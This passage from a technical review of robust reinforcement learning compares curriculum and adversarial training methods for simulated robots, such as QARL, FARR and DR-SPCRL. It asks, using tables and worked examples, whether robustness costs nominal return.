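This replaces a search over distributions with a search for one number, β. Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 6 with equal probability, so its average value is 8. With a budget of 0.11, the best β is about 4, and the adversary can raise the probability of the worse state to 73%, which lowers the expected value to 7.08. With a budget of 0.60, the best β is about 1, the probability rises to 98% and the expected value falls to 6.07. β is also the rate at which the expected value falls as the budget grows, so raising the budget from 0.11 to 0.12 lowers the value by about 0.04.

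Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, use this price to decide when to raise the budget. Their method, DR-SPCRL, starts with a small ε and updates it after each round of training:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t - \lambda \left( \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta + 2\alpha(\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{\max}) \right)$$

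A network estimates β for each state and action, and β̄ is the average over a batch. The first term in the brackets lowers the budget when robustness greatly reduces the return. The second moves the budget towards the target ε<sub>max</sub>, and α sets how strongly it does so. The step size is λ.

The two terms can balance before the budget reaches its target. They do so at

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\max} - \frac{\gamma\,\bar\beta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

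For example, with γ = 0.99, α = 1, ε<sub>max</sub> = 1 and an average β of 0.01, the budget stops at about 0.5, so the final policy would have trained at about half the intended strength.

Satheesh and colleagues compared DR-SPCRL with standard training and with training at a fixed budget of 1. They trained each policy for a million steps, with five seeds, and tested it for 100 episodes per setting. One test randomly rescaled the physical parameters by up to 10% in either direction, the closest condition to nominal in their tables. The harshest version of this test rescaled them by up to 50%. The table gives the return in the 10% test, then in the 50% test.

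| Algorithm and robot | Standard training | Fixed budget | DR-SPCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 1,468 / 386 | 1,517 / 478 | 2,339 / 935 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 1,625 / 611 | 477 / 293 | 2,015 / 636 |
| PPO, Hopper | 1,083 / 416 | 529 / 267 | 1,280 / 474 |
| SAC, HalfCheetah | 8,130 / 2,192 | 8,067 / 2,193 | 8,666 / 2,642 |
| SAC, Walker2d | 4,130 / 849 | 4,001 / 805 | 5,212 / 1,662 |
| SAC, Hopper | 1,866 / 502 | 1,782 / 459 | 2,645 / 596 |

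The fixed budget of 1 lowered PPO's return in the 10% test by 71% on Walker2d and 51% on Hopper. It also lowered return in the 50% test, so it gave the policies no protection. With SAC, the same budget changed the return by less than 5% in the 10% test and also gave no protection. The effect of a given budget evidently depends on the algorithm.

DR-SPCRL beat standard training in both tests on all three robots. Its return in the 10% test was 7% to 59% higher, and its learning curves often ended above those of standard training. It very likely did not lower nominal return in these cases. But the baselines were weak, at least for PPO. Standard PPO's return on HalfCheetah was 1,468 here, compared with 5,048 and 7,117 on the undisturbed robot in the observation-attack experiments. Part of DR-SPCRL's advantage may come from learning faster within a short training run.

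Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% in perturbed return. They give the baseline as fixed and heuristic schedules in the abstract, but as the second-strongest method in the results section. DR-SPCRL's advantage over simpler schedules varied. On HalfCheetah with SAC, raising the budget linearly gave a return of 8,950 in the 10% test, slightly better than DR-SPCRL, but with PPO it gave only 1,167.

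It is unclear how much of DR-SPCRL's gain comes from robustness, because a KL budget has no effect in a deterministic simulator. In MuJoCo, the same state and action normally lead to the same next state. Any distribution with a finite KL divergence from the nominal one must then also give that next state probability 1, so the uncertainty set contains only the nominal physics, however large ε is. The expression in the formula reduces to *V*(*s′*) − βε, which is highest as β approaches zero. Unless the implementation adds noise to the transitions, the budget therefore matters only while the network's estimate of β is wrong. This could explain why a fixed budget made so little difference to SAC.

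Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, avoid the problem by drawing possible next states from an ensemble of simulators with different physics. Their method, RAPO, uses the same formula with a temperature η = 1/β, which they describe as a knob for trading robustness against performance. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the policy in the nominal simulator.
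2. For each state and action, draw several next states from the ensemble. A network proposes η, and the algorithm adjusts it to respect the KL budget.
3. Calculate the pessimistic value of those next states and use it in a PPO update.
4. Give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly.

The weights *w* in step 4 have a budget κ of their own. They solve

$$\min_{w:\, D_{\text{KL}}(w \| \rho) \le \kappa} \; \sum_k w_k \, J(\pi, \omega_k)$$

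where ρ holds the starting weights and ω<sub>k</sub> the physics of simulator *k*. At κ = 0, this is the ordinary average over the ensemble. As κ grows, the weights concentrate on the worst simulator. If a policy earned 5,000, 4,000 and 2,000 in three equally weighted simulators, a moderate κ might shift the weights to 14%, 23% and 63%.

Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO outperformed other robust methods on physics outside the training distribution while preserving performance within it. The training distribution covers a range of physics, so performance within it does not measure nominal return.

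### A more purposeful adversary

QARL leaves the adversary's force limit alone and changes how well the adversary chooses its forces. Its adversary picks force *w* in state *s* with probability

$$\nu(w \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-Q(s,w)/\tau\big)$$

where *Q* is the policy's expected return after that force and τ is a temperature. Suppose that one force would leave the policy with a return of 10 and another with 8. At τ = 10, the adversary picks the more harmful force 55% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. At τ = 1 it does so 88% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 almost always.

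QARL draws τ from a distribution *p* and moves this distribution towards zero as the policy improves:

$$\min_{p} \; D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}[J] \ge \xi, \quad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) \le d$$

The target distribution has a mean temperature of 0.001, at which the adversary is almost perfectly purposeful. The first constraint stops the temperature from falling if the policy's expected return would drop below ξ, and the second prevents sudden jumps. On a hopping task, Reddi and colleagues set ξ to 5, which they describe as catastrophically poor. The first constraint therefore protects against collapse but allows smaller losses.

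QARL was compared with methods that raise the adversary's strength instead. Force Curriculum raises the force limit as the policy improves, and CAT (curriculum adversarial training) raises the strength on a fixed schedule. The table gives changes relative to SAC without an adversary, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Method | Return against a newly trained adversary | Return under altered physics, no adversary |
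|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Starting training with weak forces was not enough by itself. Force Curriculum did worse than RARL on both measures, although RARL used a fixed force limit and no curriculum. An adversary with a low force limit can still time its pushes perfectly, so it may be harder to learn against than one that pushes hard at random.

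Reddi and colleagues write that the other methods had worse nominal performance because strong forces hindered learning. The first column doesn't measure nominal performance directly, since an adversary was present in those tests. QARL gained 48.7% under altered physics with no adversary, so a large nominal loss is unlikely, though it might not show up in an average over many settings.

In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze in a side wind. RARL's policy got stuck in a poor solution, while QARL's learned to anchor one leg and walk with the others, and could resist winds four times as strong as those in training. Since QARL found a policy that could cope with the wind, RARL's failure came from its training.

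### Leaving out impossible settings

Some settings are so hard that no policy can do well in them, and training for them is wasted. FARR (feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning) tries to exclude them automatically. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a setting ω feasible if some policy trained specifically for it can earn at least λ:

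$$\mathcal{F}^\lambda = \big\{ \omega \in \Omega : \max_\pi J(\pi, \omega) \ge \lambda \big\}$$

The adversary may still choose any setting, but an infeasible choice costs it a large penalty *C*. The game uses the modified return

$$J^\lambda(\pi, \omega) = \begin{cases} J(\pi, \omega) & \text{if } \omega \in \mathcal{F}^\lambda \\ C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

which the policy tries to raise and the adversary tries to lower. Because *C* is large, the adversary learns to stay within the feasible set.

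Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets. One cabinet is locked, and the robot is penalized if it tries to fetch the bowl from there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying gives a return of 2 if the bowl is in the left cabinet, 1 if it is in the middle one and −1 if it is in the locked one, while not trying gives 0. An unrestricted adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns not to try. If the bowl is normally in the left cabinet, the robot's nominal return is 0 instead of 2, a nominal cost of 100%. With λ = 1, the locked cabinet is infeasible, so the robot learns to try every time and the nominal cost disappears.

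In a grid world and three MuJoCo tasks, Lanier and colleagues found that FARR had a higher worst-case return over the feasible settings than ordinary worst-case training, domain randomization, or training on regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return in the same setting. The comparison did not cover nominal return. A policy that no longer stays inactive should do better on the nominal task too, but FARR does not directly prevent a loss of nominal return. The adversary can still choose a setting in which the best policy earns just over λ, even if preparing for it makes the robot much slower under normal conditions.

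If the threshold λ is too high, FARR drops difficult settings that the robot may meet, and if it is too low, nearly impossible ones remain. FARR must also estimate the best possible return in each setting the adversary tries, which takes additional training.

### Weaker attacks in critical states

A single attack size can be harmless in one state and ruinous in another. A robot crossing open ground can recover from a badly wrong reading, but the same error on a narrow bridge may send it over the edge. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the attack in each state so that a chosen fraction α of the return at stake remains achievable:

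$$Q^{\text{attacked}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q^{\text{nominal}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

Each *Q* is the return of the best policy for the corresponding condition. If that return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then at α = 0.6 the attack must leave a return of at least 68 achievable. At α = 1 the attack cannot lower the achievable return, while at α = 0 it can be as strong as the uncertainty set allows.

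The best possible policies are unknown in practice, so the algorithm estimates these returns for a slowly updated copy of the current policy. In each state, it proceeds as follows:

1. Predict the copy's return without an attack and under attacks of the maximum size, then calculate the required return from α.
2. Compare 40 attack sizes and find the largest one that meets the requirement.
3. Draw the actual size from an exponential distribution that exceeds this limit 1% of the time.
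4. Apply the attack, then update the policy and the predictions.

The random draw makes training much milder than the limit suggests, since the average attack is only about 22% of the limit.

Training favors a safer action roughly when the action raises worst-case return by more than α/(1 − α) times the nominal return it gives up. For an action that gives up 100 points of nominal return, this threshold is 150 points at α = 0.6 and about 43 points at α = 0.3.

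In theory, training with adjusted attacks does not lower the nominal return if the worst attack can reduce the return to the same minimum in every state. The adjusted attacks then leave the ranking of actions unchanged, so the best nominal policy remains the best. The policy can still learn to recover from false readings, but training does not favor a longer, safer route, so a robot that normally crosses the bridge would keep crossing it.

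Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with false sensor readings. They trained a SAC policy for 20 million steps without attacks, then for another 30 million with attacks, using three seeds. They also varied the strength of each type of attack, so this is one of the more direct tests of how strength affects nominal return.

| Attack size in training | Nominal return | Return under attack |
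|---|---|---|
| Constant | often suffers, since the policy specializes in one attack size | best near the size used in training |
| Drawn uniformly up to a maximum | below α = 0.6 | robust to a wider range of sizes, but mostly below α = 0.6 |
| Adjusted, α = 0.6 | highest of the three overall | high across the whole range |

Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Policies trained with perturbations of a constant size did worse when the test attacks were much stronger, much weaker or absent. A policy can evidently become so specialized in handling false readings that it performs worse with accurate ones. Schott and colleagues tested only one robot, without changing its physics, and they present the results as curves, which show the direction of the differences more clearly than their size.

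### Removing the cost or choosing a better compromise?

To eliminate the loss in nominal return, a method must match standard training on the nominal task and fixed-strength training under the strongest perturbations. A method that simply trains with weaker perturbations may recover the nominal return but do worse than fixed-strength training under the strongest perturbations.

Of these methods, QARL most plausibly removed part of the cost. By the end of training, its adversary has the same force limit as RARL's and acts with almost no randomness, so the two methods end up solving nearly the same problem. If QARL solves it better, RARL's shortfall came from the way it trained. FARR changes the problem, but mostly by excluding settings in which no policy could have been very robust.

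DR-SPCRL beat the fixed budget even when the physics changed by up to 50%, although it may finish training below its target budget. Weaker training would normally reduce protection against such changes, so the fixed budget must have caused a training failure that DR-SPCRL avoided. BARPO's milder attacker gave a similar result for corrupted observations, with better returns even under the strongest attacks.

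Reward-preserving attacks look more like a compromise. In some tests, a policy trained for one attack size slightly outperformed the α = 0.6 policy at that size, but did worse on the nominal task or under stronger attacks. Someone who knows exactly how large the sensor errors will be might still prefer a policy trained for that size.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes leaving nominal training as it is and adding robustness to the trained policy afterwards. In principle, this could avoid any loss of nominal return, because the original policy can still act unchanged when nothing is wrong. In practice, the loss would depend on how reliably the added part detects normal conditions. If it misclassifies an ordinary stumble as a change in the robot's mass, it will make the policy needlessly cautious.

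## Why has robust training sometimes matched or beaten standard training on the nominal task?

Robust training can beat standard training on the nominal task only when standard training has failed to find the best available policy. Several of the largest gains mostly reflect weak baselines. Smoother learning and wider exploration may explain others, and some of these seem possible without an adversary.

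### What a gain implies

Let *J*\* be the highest nominal return that any policy can reach. No robust policy can exceed it, so if a robust policy beats a standard one,

$$J(\pi_{\text{standard}}, \omega_0) \;<\; J(\pi_{\text{robust}}, \omega_0) \;\le\; J^*$$

When robust training produces a higher nominal return than standard training, the standard policy falls short of the best possible return by at least the difference. For example, RARL's best walker policy in 2017 scored 5,854 and the best TRPO policy scored 5,418, so the TRPO policy was at least 7% below the optimum.

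A higher nominal return from robust training doesn't always mean that the standard algorithm failed at its own objective, which is usually discounted return rather than the undiscounted sum in results tables. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a fast runner earns 10 points per step but falls after 200 steps, while a careful one earns 8 points per step for all 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the fast runner has the higher discounted return, 866 to 800, but its undiscounted return is only 2,000, compared with 8,000. Robust training might favor the careful runner because it is harder to knock over. Inferring that the standard algorithm failed also assumes that both policies come from the same class, since a robust policy with memory, for instance, may beat every policy without it.

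A gain can still be useful, because nobody knows *J*\* for these robots and an engineer has to choose between the policies that training produces. But it doesn't prove that robustness requires no loss of nominal return. If the best possible walker scored 6,500 and the best robust one 6,000, robustness would lower the best achievable nominal return by 8%, even though robust training raised the measured nominal return by 8% in 2017.

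### Wider exploration

Disturbances during training could help a robot abandon a poor strategy. A hopper, for example, might earn one point per timestep for staying upright, plus more for moving forward. Standing still earns 1,000 points per episode, while early attempts at hopping end in a fall and earn less, so standard training may produce a robot that only stands. If an adversary pushes the robot, it has to move to keep its balance, and it may learn to hop as a result.

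Pinto and colleagues compare their adversary to hard-example mining, in which a learner concentrates on the cases it handles worst. They also ranked the 50 policies from each method by undisturbed return and highlight RARL's gains across this ranking on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper, which fits the idea that fewer runs got stuck. Walker2d is not among the three, although RARL's best policy gained most there, so RARL may improve the best run and reduce the number of bad runs for different reasons.

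Disturbances can also deprive the robot of useful experience. Lee and Lee write that an unregulated disturbance "often collapses nominal performance" relative to standard methods. The problem should be worst where a fall ends the episode, because the robot then never practises what comes later. In their experiments, CoDRA, whose objective discourages large forces, had its clearest advantage on InvertedDoublePendulum. A fall ends the episode on that task but not on InvertedPendulum.

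Robust training has sometimes improved nominal return even without disturbances during data collection. The NR-MDP policies of Tessler and colleagues kept most of their improvement when they collected data without disturbances. SA-PPO, which adds a penalty to the training objective and never disturbs the simulator, raised nominal return on Hopper. Wider exploration can't be the main cause of either gain, unless the changed updates themselves led the policies to explore more.

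### Robustness as regularization

Regularization means adding a penalty to the training objective, usually to favor simpler or smoother solutions. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that worst-case training is a form of regularization under certain conditions. Suppose that the rewards may differ from their nominal values by a vector of length at most α<sub>r</sub> in each state, and the transition probabilities by one of length at most α<sub>P</sub>. The worst-case value of a policy then satisfies

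$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big] - \alpha_r \lVert \pi_s \rVert - \gamma\,\alpha_P \lVert v \rVert\, \lVert \pi_s \rVert$$

where the expectation uses the nominal rewards and transitions. The length ‖π<sub>s</sub>‖ of the vector of action probabilities is 1 if the policy always takes the same action, and smaller if it spreads its choices. The penalty for uncertain transitions also grows with the values *v*, because a wrong transition matters more when more return is at stake.

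In a constructed example with one decision, two actions give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and α<sub>r</sub> is 0.5. Always taking the better action earns 1.0 nominally and 0.5 in the worst case. The policy with the highest worst-case reward takes the better action 57% of the time. It earns 0.6 in the worst case and 0.957 nominally, about 4% below the nominal maximum.

The penalty therefore lowers nominal return when training optimizes the policy perfectly. Derman and colleagues checked the equivalence on a 5 × 5 grid world, where the robust and regularized values agreed and were both below the standard value. The practical benefit was speed, since evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a search for the worst case. A later version of the work, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), also presents the equivalence as a way to reduce the computation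 needed for robust learning.

The result applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions and rectangular uncertainty sets. The fast algorithm's convergence proof also limits α<sub>P</sub>. At γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.002 for a task with 25 states, and it shrinks as the number of states grows. α<sub>P</sub> also cannot exceed the smallest probability of any next state, which is zero when the dynamics are deterministic. The guarantee therefore does not cover uncertain physics in a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo.

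Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study the entropy bonus that SAC uses. In their example, a robot pushes a puck to a goal. Standard training produces a policy that always takes one route, while training with the bonus produces a policy that uses many, some of which still work if someone places an obstacle on the table.

They prove that training with the bonus maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics. The proof requires positive rewards and random dynamics with finite entropy. The policy must also train on a different, more pessimistic reward,

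$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a]$$

where *T* is the episode length and 𝓗 measures how unpredictable the next state is. The logarithm makes a drop in reward from 2 to 1 as serious as a drop from 10 to 5, so the policy has a strong reason to avoid very low rewards. Eysenbach and Levine add that the bonus gives robustness only when its weight is relatively large.

Ordinary SAC on HalfCheetah doesn't meet these conditions. It trains on the original reward, which can be negative, and the entropy of the next state is minus infinity in a deterministic simulator with continuous states. More importantly, both this theorem and the one by Derman and colleagues concern worst-case return, so neither gives a reason to expect higher nominal return.

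Any advantage of robust training on the nominal task has to come from imperfect learning. A neural network fitted to limited experience can respond erratically to small changes in posture, and penalizing such responses may prevent occasional falls. SA-PPO's high and steady returns on Hopper fit this explanation well, but the same penalty greatly lowered nominal return on HalfCheetah.

The usual argument for regularization is much weaker on the nominal task than in ordinary machine learning. Regularization normally helps by stopping a model from fitting quirks of the training examples that new examples don't share. On the nominal task, the agent is tested under the same conditions it trained in, and the simulator can supply as many new episodes as needed. Regularization may still make learning more stable.

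### Random variation without an adversary

If varied conditions make learning easier, random disturbances should help as well as adversarial ones. Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on Walker2d with and without random disturbances, then tested every policy under both conditions. They trained 12 policies per setting for 4 million steps and ran 20 test episodes with each. The table lists the return from standard training first, then the return from training with the disturbance.

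| Disturbance | Undisturbed test | Nominal cost | Test with the training disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in observations | 3,724 / 3,683 | +1% | 2,522 / 3,036 |
| Noise in actions | 3,679 / 3,597 | +2% | 2,096 / 3,044 |
| Physics redrawn at every step | 3,756 / 3,762 | 0% | 3,134 / 3,225 |
| Physics redrawn for each episode | 3,725 / 3,418 | +8% | 3,229 / 2,985 |

Robust training did not clearly raise nominal return for any of the four disturbances. Every row uses the same kind of standard training, yet the nominal return of the standard policies varies by 77 points, so differences of 1% or 2% are too small to be meaningful. The 8% loss is about 1.6 standard errors and could also be chance. Training with action noise gave the best tradeoff, raising return under that noise by 45% with almost no loss of nominal return.

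Random variation did better on the other robots. Zhao and colleagues summarize the results by the area under the curve of return against the strength of the test disturbance. The area here is on roughly the same scale as an average return, and the next table gives it for tests with changed physics. "Adversarial readings" means training with an adversary that alters the observations, and the small network has 16 units per layer instead of 64.

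| Task | PPO | Domain randomization | Random noise in readings | Adversarial readings | Entropy bonus | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,114 | 2,233 | 2,314 | 1,086 | 3,272 | 2,316 |
| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,940 | 1,168 | 1,186 | 1,780 | 1,970 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,871 | 3,748 | 3,589 | 2,035 | 2,677 | 3,035 |
| InvertedPendulum | 942 | 999 | 775 | 406 | 1,000 | 999 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 7,014 | 8,174 | 1,179 | 6,667 | 7,437 | 8,032 |

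Domain randomization improved on PPO in all five tasks and doubled its score on HalfCheetah. The adversary lowered the score in four of them. Random noise in the readings greatly helped on HalfCheetah but wrecked training on InvertedDoublePendulum, so disturbances don't reliably make learning easier.

These scores are not nominal returns. On Walker2d, domain randomization had the better score despite a lower nominal return. Still, the policy whose score doubled on HalfCheetah probably also improved close to the nominal physics.

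The small network and the entropy bonus also improved on PPO in every task, without disturbances during training. A researcher who added an adversary and saw similar gains might credit the adversary, even though a smaller network would have done as well.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether PPO variants with higher training return were more robust. Across seven variants, training return and robustness were negatively correlated in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance. With so few variants, only three of those correlations are statistically significant. Training return also only approximates nominal return, because some variants presumably earned it under disturbances. Still, the pattern doesn't support the idea that techniques for robustness usually raise nominal return as well.

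One good counterexample to the view that random variation is enough comes from InvertedDoublePendulum, where CoDRA's restrained adversary evidently provided a benefit that random masses did not. Lee and Lee compared CoDRA with domain randomization, which has no adversary. CoDRA did better both with no disturbance and in at least eight of nine combinations of altered masses, although it had trained only with forces.

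### Weak or undertrained baselines

A robust method can also score higher because its standard baseline is weak. The next table compares robust policies from earlier sections with their own baselines and with the strongest standard baseline from another experiment on the same robot. The robust policy's lead is in brackets.

| Robust policy | Undisturbed return | Own baseline | Strongest baseline elsewhere |
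|---|---|---|---|
| RARL, HalfCheetah | 5,444 | TRPO, 5,093 (+7%) | TD3, 11,300 (−52%) |
| RARL, Walker2d | 5,854 | TRPO, 5,418 (+8%) | PPO, 4,662 (+26%) |
| M2TD3 with forces, Walker2d | 4,590 | TD3, 4,180 (+10%) | TRPO, 5,418 (−15%) |
| M2TD3 with varied mass, Ant | at least 3,840 | TD3, 3,020 (at least +27%) | PPO, 5,687 (−32% at worst) |
| SA-PPO, Hopper | 3,705 | PPO, 3,167 (+17%) | TRPO, 3,614 (+3%) |
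| DDPG with SA-PPO's penalty, Walker2d | 4,540 | DDPG, 1,870 (+143%) | TRPO, 5,418 (−16%) |
| DDPG with SA-PPO's penalty, Ant | 2,254 | DDPG, 1,487 (+52%) | PPO, 5,687 (−60%) |

Only two of the seven robust policies clearly keep their lead. The two largest gains, both over DDPG, become losses. RARL gained 7% on HalfCheetah, but a standard algorithm later earned more than twice RARL's return.

These comparisons are rough because the experiments differ in simulator version, amount of training and choice of runs (the best of 50 for TRPO, the mean for TD3 and the median under attack for PPO). Ant is the least certain case, because versions of that task differ in observations and rewards. PPO alone earned between 3,724 and 4,662 on the undisturbed Walker2d in three sets of experiments, a 25% spread that is larger than most of the gains credited to robust training with TRPO, TD3 or PPO.

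A baseline can be weak even when it was tuned carefully. Pinto and colleagues chose TRPO's settings by grid search, and their standard walker is the best in any of these experiments. A weak baseline also doesn't explain how the robust method found a better policy with the same base algorithm. It mainly suggests that a better standard algorithm could have found one too.

Unequal amounts of data can produce the same effect. Dong and colleagues pool episodes from the *k* worst adversaries in each of ROLAH's policy updates. If every method collects the same number of episodes per adversary, ROLAH's policy learns from *k* times as many episodes per update as RARL's, and ranking the adversaries takes more episodes still. Larger batches make policy updates less noisy, which alone could raise nominal return.

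To separate these causes, someone would need to train one algorithm with no disturbance, with random disturbances, with an adversary, and with only a penalty on sensitivity. Each version would need the same number of simulator steps, policy updates and tuning trials. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 on these tasks seems to do all of this.

### Which explanation fits which gain

The exploration explanation fits RH-UCRL best, because H-UCRL shares its base algorithm and exploring with both players helped when the adversary applied forces. Exploration may also explain why RARL had fewer bad runs in 2017, though extra policy updates could be the cause instead. The lead of RARL's best walker policy could be due to chance.

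Regularization could explain the gains of SA-PPO on Hopper and NR-MDP with DDPG, because neither gain depended on disturbing the robot during data collection. Kamalaruban and colleagues' noisy updates also succeeded without an adversary, which suggests that how a policy learns can matter more than the adversary it trains against. NR-MDP's gain may still be due in large part to DDPG's weakness.

Domain randomization also seems to have beaten standard TD3 on Ant, so training with varied masses was probably enough for a gain, without M2TD3's search for the worst mass. The weak TD3 baseline may explain the result equally well.

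ROLAH's 22% gain on Hopper is harder to explain. RARL, which uses a single adversary, gained only 1% in the same experiments, so ROLAH's improvement could come from the variety of adversaries or from the additional data. The cause of CoDRA's gain on InvertedDoublePendulum is also unclear. Training with random masses didn't reproduce it, but CoDRA and its standard baseline both use DDPG, and a stronger standard algorithm might balance the poles just as well.
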